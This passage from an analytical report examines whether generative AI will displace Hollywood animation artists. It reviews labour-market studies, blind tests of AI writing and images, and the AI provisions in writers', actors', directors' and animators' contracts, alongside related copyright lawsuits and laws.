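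AI probably displaced far fewer people by 2026 than CVL expected, perhaps because the executives were describing what they hoped to do. CVL predicted that AI alone would affect 118,500 jobs. Production lost about 42,600 jobs from all causes between December 2023 and February 2026, a fall of 19%, and most of the fall came in 2024, when studios had other reasons to cut. CVL's figure covered a workforce more than twice as large, though, and included jobs that would be merged or changed, which an official count of jobs doesn't measure.

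### Studies of creative workers

Researchers can isolate the effect of AI more easily on freelance websites, where they can compare jobs that AI does well with jobs it can't do. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied nearly 1.4 million job posts on a large freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% after image generators arrived, and posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release, both relative to posts for work that depended on manual skills. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complicated and paid better, but more freelancers competed for each.

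Being good at the job may not protect people from losing work to AI. An earlier study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, writers and editors on the freelancing site Upwork won 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Freelancers with the best records did no better than the rest, and perhaps worse. A studio animator with a union contract is in a different position from somebody selling logos online, and both studies cover only the early months of tools that have since improved greatly. But they show that clients took up AI within months and hired fewer people as a result.

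*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) comes closest to testing Katzenberg's forecast. It compares an online market for stock images before and after the market accepted AI-generated images. The number of images for sale rose sharply, and buyers benefited from the wider choice, but artists who didn't use AI left the market. If the same happens in film, Katzenberg will be right about output, but his reassurance to the artist who asked about her profession will prove wrong unless she starts using the new tools.

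Other evidence is less worrying. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations that chatbots might affect, including journalism and marketing, to official records of their pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, but by 2024 the study found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out all but small ones. Employees may be safer than freelancers because an employer has to decide to dismiss them, while a client can just not post the next job. Most film artists work from project to project, which makes them more like freelancers.

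The answers are worse when researchers ask creative workers themselves. In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey of 258 published novelists, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income. Some of them must be guessing, since a novelist can't know why a reader didn't buy her book.

### Who would gain and who would lose?

Disney's agreement with the software company Adobe suggests how a studio might use the savings. Lang (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art*, that Adobe will build AI models trained on Disney's own characters and films. One use is to turn an artist's sketch into finished concept art, the detailed paintings that show the rest of a project team what a place or character should look like. Disney's theme park designers are already doing this. The artist still comes up with the idea and sketches it, but the software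 does the painting, which used to take much of her time. If she can finish in a day what took her a week, Disney will need fewer artists unless it asks for several times as many paintings. It may well, since designers like to have alternatives.

Lang contrasts the agreement with Disney's continuing layoffs, but the layoffs began well before it. Disney announced 7,000 job cuts in 2023, and Pixar cut about 14% of its staff in 2024 after it stopped making series for Disney's streaming service. So the layoffs aren't evidence that Disney has replaced its artists with Adobe's software. But a company that is already cutting staff will probably keep much of the saving as profit. Disney is hiring in one area and has committed about $180 million to recruiting people from the chatbot company Character.AI.

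Even if total employment rose, the new jobs might go to different people in different places. Most of the team that made *Hell Grind* worked in Kazakhstan. AI gave them a chance to make a feature they would otherwise have had little hope of making, and they have as much right to work in film as anyone in Burbank. But their wages don't support a lighting artist in Burbank who loses her job. She would also need to learn to write prompts and pick one shot out of 64, and her years of practice at placing lights would count for less.

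Beginners may lose the most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP payroll records to follow millions of American workers. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The fall was clearest among programmers and customer service staff, though other economists dispute how much of it AI caused. Beginners in animation are also exposed, because studios have traditionally given them the repetitive tasks that would go to AI first, such as cleaning up a model or animating a figure in the background. Experienced animators could then supervise the software, but fewer juniors would be learning to replace them.

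## Can AI create, or only reason?

When Katzenberg told an artist that AI would "certainly not" end her profession, he relied on the claim that AI can reason but can't create. If that is true, studios will still need people to invent their films, however cheap the images become. Parts of the claim are already false. AI models have found new mathematics, and trained writers have preferred short AI passages to ones by other trained writers. But AI still does worse than people at writing scripts and at making images without human ideas, and no model is known to have made a good feature film without people choosing its shots.

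### Where the letter draws the line

According to 진's summary of the letter, reasoning improves what already exists, while creating starts from a blank page and draws on things like empathy and accident. Katzenberg took this distinction from a chatbot's answer, and Pearl thought the distinction was too obvious to explain.

Pearl is right that creating and reasoning mean different things, but it's much less obvious that a machine can reason and not create. Ada Lovelace made a similar claim in 1843 about Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine. She said it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" because it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. That argument applies poorly to today's models, because their developers don't write the rules by which a model picks its next word and often can't explain them.

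Katzenberg's own examples blur the line between creating and reasoning. To show artists' devotion, he describes them redoing a second of film because, as Knapp quotes him, "the ninth version wasn't quite right". Those artists are evaluating and improving something that exists, which is his definition of reasoning. His best films also drew on earlier work. *The Lion King* borrows from *Hamlet*, and DreamWorks adapted *Shrek* from a picture book by William Steig. Accident is the easiest ingredient of creativity to give a machine, since an image model starts every picture from random noise. An artist's skill lies more in noticing which accidents are worth keeping.

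The claim is easier to check in parts. Researchers can test whether AI's output is new and varied, whether people think it is good, and whether someone has to pick out the good results. They can't test the belief that art must come from a maker who feels something. Leo Tolstoy held a version of this belief, arguing that artists pass on feelings they have lived through. When a reader prefers one passage to another, she is judging the words, and her preference doesn't show whether anyone felt anything while producing them.

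### New mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can originate something. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. It constructed "exotic" spheres, spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. The model relied on a great deal of earlier human work, as any mathematician would, but nobody had found such a sphere before. A computer can check a proof, but not whether a death scene is moving. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that a program can mark millions of a model's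 answers right or wrong during training, while judging a story takes readers, who are slow and disagree. The new mathematics therefore refutes the claim that AI can't originate anything, but it is weak evidence that AI can write a good film.

### Blind tests of writing

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American postgraduate programmes in creative writing. The writers earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 famous authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same brief as the writers, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen.

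In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further on a smaller collection of text, separately for each of 30 living authors. They used each author's complete works, except the passages that the human writers had imitated. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared a human passage with an AI passage and chose the better one without knowing which was which.

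The study reports its results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI passage, and a ratio below 1 means they favoured the human one. The percentages in brackets express each ratio as how often readers chose AI.

| Judges | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
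| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

When the models were given only instructions, the trained writers strongly preferred the human writing. Writers in other research have made similar complaints about AI stories, which *Fabula* (2026) lists as repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable endings with a moral. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés. A program for detecting AI text caught 97% of the passages produced from instructions alone but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, while the human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't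 include editing the raw text into a book.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion paper with 131 general readers, found the same reversal. The trained writers preferred human work 82.7% of the time at first, and AI work 62% of the time after the AI was fine-tuned. Some of them had an identity crisis about their taste when they learned what they had chosen. In a *New York Times* quiz, more than 86,000 readers compared passages without knowing their origin, and a smaller majority, 54%, preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues.

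These results are strong evidence against the idea that machine prose is always recognisably lifeless. They are weaker evidence against Katzenberg's point about the blank page, because nobody in the main study started from one. The brief specified what would happen, so the model only had to decide how to tell it. The human writers also had to imitate somebody else's voice, which favours a model trained on everything that person has published, and they might have done better in their own. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict. And 450 words is about two pages, while a feature script runs to a hundred or more and has to resolve at the end what it set up at the start.

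### Scripts, pictures and video

AI has done less well with scripts. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote scripts for short dramas using a library of writing skills drawn from twenty novels. Five readers compared them with human scripts. The human version won 47 of 75 comparisons, lost 21 and tied 7, a lead of 35 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 15 to 53. Without the library, the human lead was larger. Readers complained that the AI dialogue sounded "too literary" and "not like real speech", and some found the emotion stronger at key moments in the human scripts. But the only professional screenwriter among them preferred the AI script in 9 of 15 pairs. The test was small, and it was imperfect because two of the other readers had co-written the paper.

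The evidence is slightly more reassuring for artists who draw. *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025) asked 255 people to rate pictures for qualities such as originality and beauty, and combined the ratings into one creativity score. Trained artists scored highest, 0.42 above people without artistic training and 0.97 above AI working with little human guidance. When the prompts contained people's ideas, the AI pictures scored about the same as those by untrained people. The image model was an early one by the standards of late 2026, so the gap has probably narrowed.

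The answer can also depend on which pictures are chosen. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) found nearly equal average scores, 3.3 out of 5 for AI paintings and 3.2 for human ones. But it used only four paintings, in two pairs, so one more pair could have tipped the average either way. The AI painting won the first pair by 3.9 to 2.7, and the human one won the second by 3.4 to 3.0.

Video matters most to Hollywood, but good comparisons between AI and human work are hard to find. *COMIC* (2026) collected 22 ratings for each of five AI systems that make comedy sketches. In one question, viewers judged whether a video was funnier than the average human-made sketch, but they had to rely on their memory of other sketches. *How Do Professional Editors Evaluate the Editing Quality of AI-Generated Cinematic Video* (2026) had six professional editors criticise 70 AI adverts, each 15 seconds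 long, to learn what standards editors use. In a pilot, the editors kept mixing complaints about problems such as awkward physics into their comments on the editing. A fair test would give a human crew and an AI team the same script and budget, and show both films to an audience that didn't know which was which.

### Do the models repeat one another?

A model could write well and still be a poor replacement for writers if it kept writing the same thing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own habits, most should have come from one or two. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared AI answers with human ones in several languages, including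 Japanese and Basque, and found that the effect generally held across them. Its size depended much more on how well a model handled the language than on features of the language itself.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think the original study overstated its case. The study reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, but Schaeffer and colleagues found more than two when they sorted the metaphors by what each compared time to. They also object that the study compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests, because any two stories about a dog will be more alike than a story about a dog and a recipe. Some sameness remained under a stricter comparison, but better prompts reliably produced more variety, which suggests that part of the problem is how people use the models. Schaeffer and colleagues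 leave open whether the hivemind is real.

The models aren't interchangeable. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could each name the company behind 98% of a set of short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. So each company's models have recognisable habits, even if several of them use the same metaphor. This doesn't help a studio much, because a writer who relies on one company's model may pick up the same habits as everyone else who uses it.

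In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some writers get story ideas from a chatbot. Readers rated those writers' stories more highly, which gave each writer a reason to use the chatbot, but the stories resembled one another more than those written without help. If studios use chatbots in the same way, each film might improve a little while the year's films become more alike. A writer with an unusual idea would then have something scarce to sell, if a studio wanted it.

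### Who picks the good version?

Katzenberg's case for human taste is strongest on choosing. The makers of *Hell Grind* kept one clip in 64, and the picture study found that AI did much better when people supplied the ideas. When the same study used GPT-4o as a judge, it was worse than people at telling the groups apart and gave AI pictures inflated scores.

Some evidence suggests that machines could take over some of the choosing. GPT-4o's ratings moved closer to people's after it saw examples that people had rated. *COMIC* has its scripts compete in a tournament before a panel of AI critics and turns the top four into videos. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) examined nearly 1,400 very short stories by models at different stages of training. Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful, made the stories more predictable but barely increased the models' preference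 for predictable stories when they acted as judges. A model that writes dull stories may therefore be able to recognize a livelier one, so a developer could have it write a thousand stories and choose the best, though a cinema audience might not like its choice.

### What critics saw at AI film festivals

Festivals for AI films have grown quickly. News On Japan's *AI Film Festival Japan Draws 730 Entries From More Than 60 Countries* describes the second year of a Tokyo event, where most entries were shorts and animation. Brian Welk of the film site IndieWire served on the jury of the Reply AI Film Festival in Venice and watched six hours of submissions. gen-ai.news' *What I Learned Watching Six Hours of Gen-AI Short Films* (2026) reports that he kept seeing the same visual styles in unrelated films. Many were dreamlike or surreal, perhaps because a dream hides a model's mistakes, and the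 stories were often weaker than the technology.

In *AI didn’t ruin these films. It made them possible* (2026), Thorbecke describes going to an AI film festival expecting slop and being surprised by how much humanity was on the screen. The two critics don't necessarily disagree, since a juror has to watch the weak entries too, while an audience normally sees what a jury has already picked. Phillip Lim's *Why the backlash against ‘soulless’ AI movies misses the point* (2026), in The Straits Times, makes a complaint close to Welk's. Lim argues that AI can reproduce beautiful lighting and sweeping camera movements, but that cinema also needs a point of view to give each image a purpose.

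A director can supply that point of view and use AI for the images. The good festival films are therefore evidence that artists can make something worthwhile with AI, which supports Katzenberg's old comparison with a paintbrush. But people decided what the films were about and when they were finished, so the films don't establish that AI can create by itself. Traditional animation festivals are still deciding what to allow. In *Annecy, Ottawa, Manchester Programmers Weigh In On GenAI*, Gaur (2026) asked programmers at three of them which uses of AI they would accept, as Manchester moved to ban entries made with generative AI.

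### How long can the reassurance last?

Most of Katzenberg's answer rests on what AI couldn't yet do in 2026, but the artist who questioned him presumably wanted to know about the rest of her career. Models still struggle to sustain a long story, write natural dialogue and recognise their own best work. None of these is obviously a permanent limit. When trained writers judged the prose, AI given only instructions lost to human writers about three times in four. After fine-tuning, which cost $81 an author, one of the same models won more often than it lost, and that model is now far out of date. Chakrabarty and colleagues think it is "merely a matter of time" before models can write long narratives too. They may be too confident, since progress is harder to measure, and probably slower, when a program can't check the answers. But Katzenberg gives no reason to expect these limits to last twenty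 years.

No improvement in the models would refute the belief that art needs a maker who feels something. That belief could also protect artists' income if audiences care who made a film and respond less well when they learn that AI was involved. But it would protect few of the jobs in an animation studio, because one director who feels deeply about a film is enough to meet the requirement, whether 500 artists worked on it or 31. If art also needs human taste, the director alone could supply that too.

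"Not yet" would have been a more accurate answer than "Certainly not", at least for an artist who mainly carries out other people's ideas. It would also have made the letter's advice more urgent. Artists can ask the most for their taste and imagination while studios can't get them elsewhere, so a guild that expects the models to improve has good reason to negotiate lasting terms early.

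## What terms have artists won on consent, credit and pay?

Artists had been bargaining over AI for three years before Katzenberg advised them to. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and both guilds won better AI terms in 2026. Actors now have a good deal of control over digital copies of themselves, and writers keep their pay and credit if a studio gives them a chatbot's draft. But no guild contract lets artists stop a studio from training a model on work the studio owns, or guarantees them payment if it does. Book authors have done better because they usually own their work and could sue.

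### Who could grant what the letter asks for?

According to 진's summary, the letter asks AI developers to get artists' consent, pay them, credit them and involve them in designing the models. The first three demands were already familiar. The FTC (2023), which enforces American consumer and competition law, gave consent, credit and compensation a section each in a staff report on what creative workers had told it about generative AI. One heading quotes a call for "a system that is opt-in. Not opt-out."

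Only a copyright owner can license a work for training. An artist who doesn't own her work gets a say only if her contract requires the studio to ask her first, or if Congress passes a law giving her that right. There are more ways for artists to get paid. A developer can pay for a licence, a studio can agree to pass on part of the fee, a court can order damages, and Congress could set a price, as it did for recordings in 1909.

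Studios and guilds settle screen credit by contract, but credit for helping to train a model is harder to settle. "Hollywood's 8 Rules for AI", which the Mozilla Foundation published, includes the rule that AI "should trace where its inspirations come from", but today's models can't do this reliably. A developer could publish a list of everything it trained on, but being one of millions of names on that list would do little for an artist's career.

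Artists' demand to help design the models is the hardest to enforce. Guilds bargain with the studios that employ their members, but most AI developers don't employ guild members. Unless a studio builds its own tools, artists depend on developers choosing to consult them.

### Who owns an animator's drawing?

If an animator at Walt Disney Animation Studios draws a fox for a new film, US copyright law treats the drawing as work made for hire. Disney counts as its author and owns it from the start, unless she and Disney have signed an agreement to the contrary. The result is usually the same for freelancers, because a commissioned contribution to a film is also work made for hire if both sides sign a document calling it that, and studios normally insist on one.

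An AI company that wants to train on the fox therefore needs consent from Disney, which sets the price and keeps the fee. If the company trains on it without asking, Disney decides whether to sue and collects any damages. Disney doesn't need anyone's permission to train its own model on the fox. The animator gets her wages, which must be at least $64.93 an hour from November 2026 under The Animation Guild's (2026) contract with the studio. She can't reclaim the rights to the drawing later either. Authors who sign away their rights can usually take them back after 35 years, but not for work made for hire.

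Animation Magazine's *Hollywood Responds to OpenAI & Google Challenges to Copyright* reported that hundreds of entertainers signed an open letter in March 2025, after OpenAI and Google told the US government that the law allows, or should allow, training on copyrighted work without permission or payment. The signatories wanted AI companies to negotiate "appropriate licenses with copyright holders", according to The A.V. Club's *Hundreds of entertainers sign open letter calling for AI copyright protection*. The copyright holder for a studio film is the studio, so if OpenAI had done exactly what the letter asked, it could have paid Disney for an animated fox and its animator would have received nothing.

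Studios own the films that writers, actors and directors work on, but their guilds won residuals, which are extra payments when a film is shown again or sold in a new form. A guild could likewise demand a share of the fees for training AI on films. Animators are in a weaker position, because the residuals on their work go into union health and pension plans instead of to the artists.

### What the guild contracts provide

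The table lists the main AI terms in force in December 2026. Some of the animators' terms come from the guild's separate contract with Walt Disney Animation Studios.

| | Writers | Actors | Directors | Animators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract runs until | May 2030 | June 2030 | Mid-2030 | July 2027 |
| What studios may not do | Treat AI as a writer, or make a writer use it | Replace a human role with an AI performer that adds no "significant additional value" | Give a director's duties to AI | Demand prompts in a way that displaces a colleague (Disney) |
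| What needs the artist's consent | Using AI to write | Many uses of a digital replica | Nothing, but studios must consult on creative uses | Scanning her face or voice (Disney) |
| What studios pay | Normal pay when a writer works from AI text | At least a day's pay for a replica, often with residuals | The cost of AI training courses | Nothing extra |
| Training models on their work | Notice of some licences, then a meeting | The same | The same | No limits |

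Writers stopped work on 2 May 2023 and could return on 27 September, according to DLA Piper (2023). Perkins Coie explains that under the contract they won, AI can't be a writer and its output isn't "literary material", the contract's term for writers' work. A studio therefore can't generate a first draft with AI and pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. The two sides agreed on training only that writers could still argue that training AI on their work broke the contract or the law.

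The Writers Guild of America's 2026 contract adds a requirement that studios notify the guild when they license scripts for AI training (WGA, 2026). The guild may then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", but it can't block the licence, and the studio doesn't have to offer money. The requirement applies only when an unaffiliated company pays the studio for scripts to train a commercially available system open to the public, so a studio doesn't have to report training a model for its own use. Lionsgate's arrangement with Runway and Disney's with Adobe would probably fall outside a clause like this, since both involve models tuned for the studio that owns the material.

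Actors struck from July to November 2023. Their union, SAG-AFTRA (2023), reported that 78% of those voting approved the resulting contract. The contract introduced consent and payment for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real actor's face, body or voice. But when members asked whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who wouldn't consent to a replica, SAG-AFTRA answered that "the short answer is yes". An unknown actor, unlike a star, may therefore have to consent to get the job.

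The 2026 contract closed several gaps, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The contract also protects an actor when a studio builds her replica from ordinary footage instead of a scan. If a studio uses a replica that somebody else made, such as one the actor commissioned herself, it must pay her at least the daily minimum, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them. For films that start shooting from July 2027, a studio also needs an actor's consent before using a replica to dub her into another language. During a strike, a studio may not use an actor's replica for work she could have refused to do in person.

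SAG-AFTRA did less well on "synthetics", AI performers who look human but don't copy any recognisable actor. The best known is Tilly Norwood. The union was expected to ask studios to pay into a fund what a human would have earned, a proposal known in the industry as the "Tilly Tax". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports, citing studio sources, that the studios wouldn't consider it. Instead, a studio that wants to use a synthetic in a human role must notify the union, bargain, and show that the synthetic brings "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a replica, a phrase the contract doesn't define. If the union objects, an arbitrator can award damages that exceed the lost wages. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who led the union's negotiations, thinks the uncertainty itself will put producers off. He may be right for now, but most of the protection would disappear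 if an arbitrator accepted a large cost saving as significant value.

Advertisers had already accepted something like the tax. Under the 2025 commercials contract, a producer who uses a synthetic performer in an advert that also features a human performer owes one and a half session fees, plus pension and health contributions, according to DLA Piper (2025).

Directors reached their 2023 deal without striking, while the writers were on strike. Studios agreed that a person must perform directors' duties and that they would consult before using AI for creative elements. The Harvard law journal article *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) attributes the milder language to the smaller threat to directors' jobs. The main addition in 2026 is control over AI footage. A director has the same authority over a shot whether a camera or a model produced it, a rule that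 the DGA's guide for television directors, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), sums up as "footage is footage". The studio must also tell a director, while negotiating her employment, whether and how it plans to use AI, as TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reports. Studios will pay for courses in AI skills and, as they agreed with the writers and actors, give notice of training licences.

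Animators have the weakest terms. In 2024 the Animation Guild tried and failed to restrict training on the work its members do for studios, according to Perkins Coie's *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks*. It also failed to win the right to refuse to use generative AI, which writers already had. Three people on its negotiating committee opposed the deal over AI, but members ratified it that December. The Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024) reports pay rises of 7%, 4% and 3.5% over three years. The guild promised to pursue the AI issue through lobbying, formal grievances and tax incentives for human-made work, according to TheWrap's *Animation Guild Ratifies New Contract With Studios and Streamers*. Some artists don't have even this contract, including those at Pixar, which isn't a union studio.

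Under the separate Disney contract, the company "may require employees to use any AI System", including for creative work. It must warn an animator in writing if she might have to use generative AI. If the schedule allows, she can ask for a consultation and suggest another way to do the job, but Disney makes the decision. Her credit stays the same, and if someone sues over AI output she produced at work, Disney normally covers the cost. The guild can take a dispute to an arbitrator, but the arbitrator cannot restrict Disney's use of AI.

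The same contract gives her a much stronger right over her own face and voice. Disney needs her consent before scanning them for a film, can't make consent a condition of employment, and can't punish her for refusing. On paper, she has better protection against scanning than an actor had in 2023. But the clause doesn't cover her drawings and performances, which a studio needs if it wants to automate animation.

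Disney also has to meet the guild twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss the AI tools it is using or plans to use. The two sides can talk about lost jobs and whether AI is affecting the hiring of beginners. The guild's representatives have to sign confidentiality agreements, so they may not be free to tell members what they learn. This is the closest any of the four contracts comes to the letter's demand that artists help design the models, but it isn't very close, because the guild hears about tools Disney has already chosen and doesn't help decide what they should do.

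### The Kennedy group's framework

A month before Katzenberg's letter, another group of Hollywood insiders published its own ideas on using AI. Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, revealed that Kathleen Kennedy, the producer and former president of Lucasfilm, had been holding private meetings with Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, since November 2023. Rushfield attended but couldn't publish a full list of members, who he says include Oscar-winning film-makers, well-known actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley. Those he names include Mira Lane, a Google vice president, and Jessica Sittig, a technologist who has worked at Google and Apple. About 120 people took part in the August 2026 event that produced the group's first public document.

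According to Magpie's summary, *Human Generative Workflows* divides AI use into three kinds. The first is routine technical help, such as removing noise from a picture. The second, which gives the paper its title, is work in which artists direct a model closely, train it further on their own material and revise the results in detail. The third is material that a model produces from prompts alone as a substitute for human work. The group thinks studios can copyright the first two kinds but probably not the third. It hopes contracts and credits will distinguish between the three, so that people stop arguing about "AI" as if it were one thing.

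The framework is voluntary, even for the studios whose executives attended. The Copyright Office and the courts, not the group, decide what is copyrightable. The framework's categories could still be useful if a guild wrote them into a contract. For instance, a ban on using prompt-only material to replace animators would be clearer than a ban on AI, though the two sides would probably argue about how much revision makes a shot count as human-made.

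The categories depend on who controls the result, not on whose work trained the model. The paper's example is Connie He's animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, for which the team trained Google's Imagen further on the film's own artwork. The artists on the film may all have agreed to that, but the artists whose pictures Imagen was first trained on had no part in the decision. The framework therefore helps more with control and credit than with the letter's demand for consent. A studio has good reason to like the second category, because it would own the copyright in whatever its artists made that way.

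### What the courts have decided

American lawsuits about AI training mostly depend on fair use, a rule that allows some uses of protected work without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it damages the original's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco reasoned quite differently about language models trained on books. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use and compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence, but he thought training without permission would often be illegal, since a flood of AI books could ruin the market for human-written ones.

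Alsup also found that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of more than seven million pirated books. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, before lawyers' fees. Trade book authors would normally split the money equally with their publishers. The settlement covered only books registered with the Copyright Office in time, and it didn't give Anthropic permission to train on them in future. The payment is impressive, but it is for piracy. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys and scans one copy of each book might owe authors nothing more.

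Film artists can't easily repeat the authors' success because most of them don't own what they make, but their studios can sue. Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025, saying its users could produce images of Darth Vader, Shrek and the Minions on request. The studios listed about 150 works, and the law allows up to $150,000 for each one infringed deliberately, so the maximum for those works would be around $22.5 million. Midjourney replied that training is fair use and that dozens of its subscribers had Disney or Universal email addresses. Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar case that September. The court hadn't decided the fair use question by the end of 2025.

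If the studios win, developers will probably need licences to train on films, which would help meet the letter's demands for consent and payment. But the studios would give the consent and receive the money. The artists who designed Shrek would benefit only indirectly, if at all, by facing less competition from unlicensed models.

A lawsuit by artists who own their work may matter more to them. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen, the concept artist Karla Ortiz and others sued Stability AI, Midjourney and other image companies over pictures the companies had used for training. In August 2024 a federal judge allowed their main copyright claims to proceed. Ortiz, who has worked on Marvel films, owns her personal paintings but not the designs she makes for a studio. Even a complete victory would not protect the artists' styles, because copyright covers particular works and not a way of drawing.

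European courts have also ruled on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a London judge found that Stability's image model didn't, because it doesn't store the pictures. A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The cases involved different laws and evidence, but they suggest that a developer faces more legal risk if its model can reproduce a work nearly exactly than if the model has only learned from it.

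### Disney's licence to OpenAI

Disney refused, sued and bargained within a few months. When OpenAI launched its Sora app in September 2025, copyright owners initially had to say which characters they wanted kept out. Disney reportedly opted out at once. After complaints from the film industry, OpenAI soon promised owners more control, and in December Disney and OpenAI announced their three-year licence.

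Disney's licence to OpenAI covered animated and masked characters, creatures, costumes and props, but not actors' faces or voices. Disney could license Buzz Lightyear's appearance without asking his designers, but the licence didn't include Tom Hanks's voice as Woody. A few months later, writers and actors won a notification requirement, but it wouldn't have applied to this agreement because the agreement reportedly didn't allow OpenAI to train on Disney's films. The Writers Guild said Disney appeared to approve the theft of Guild members' work. Neither company announced any payment for the artists who had drawn the characters.

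OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026, which ended the arrangement with Disney before anyone could see how it would work over time. The arrangement still showed that a developer will pay in some form for famous characters, even when it believes that training on protected work is legal. But Disney was also going to invest in OpenAI, so the licence is a poor guide to what a drawing is worth.

### Laws on training and likeness

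Congress hasn't passed a law on whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work. In a May 2025 opinion that doesn't bind judges, the Copyright Office concluded that only some training is fair use. It said developers have a weak fair use defence when they copy huge numbers of works to make competing material, especially if they obtained the works illegally. The Office preferred to let a market for licences develop before asking Congress to intervene.

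Several bills would go further. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer to find out whether it had trained on their work. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025 would let people sue developers that used their protected work or personal data without express consent. Neither was law by the end of 2025. A right based on copyright ownership would again go to Disney and not to its animators, unless Congress extended it to the people who made the work.

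Legal protection for likenesses comes mostly from individual states. Tennessee has protected people's voices against imitation since July 2024. In California, since January 2025, a contract can let a studio replace a performer's work with a digital replica only if it describes the intended uses reasonably specifically or a lawyer or union negotiated for the performer. California also requires the heirs' consent for many replicas of dead performers. Since January 2026, it has required AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the country control over realistic replicas of their voice and appearance. It has support from both parties, SAG-AFTRA and some large technology companies, but Congress hadn't passed it by the end of 2025.

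Like the guild contracts, these laws let an actor ask for money before a studio copies her face, because she owns her likeness. An animator puts just as much of herself into a character's walk, but she can't do the same because the studio owns it.

### Strikes, lawsuits and bargaining

The artists with the best terms both fought AI and bargained over it, which Katzenberg treats as alternatives. Writers won the right to refuse AI, and actors won the right to control their replicas, by striking in 2023. The 2026 improvements came through ordinary bargaining, and all three guilds reached agreement before their contracts ran out. The studios' memory of the 2023 strikes probably helped. The directors have never needed to strike over AI, but they already had more power on a film set than almost anyone else and weren't asking for as much.

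The animators bargained without striking and got the least, but a strike might not have won them more. Many of them were out of work in 2024, and studios can send animation abroad far more easily than they can replace a famous actor. A walkout might have sped up both outsourcing and automation.

The writers, actors and directors have settled most of these questions until 2030. That is a long time in AI, since ChatGPT didn't exist four years before the writers' new contract began. The Animation Guild's main agreement runs only until 31 July 2027, according to the guild's *Contracts & Wages*, so animation workers, the ones Katzenberg knows best, will be the next to test his advice. They could ask for a share of any fee a studio earns by licensing their work for training, and for a payment when the studio trains its own models on it. None of the other three guilds has won a guarantee of either.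 The payment for a studio's own training would be worth more, since studios such as Disney are already building models from their own films.

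## Does refusing AI make artists or studios irrelevant?

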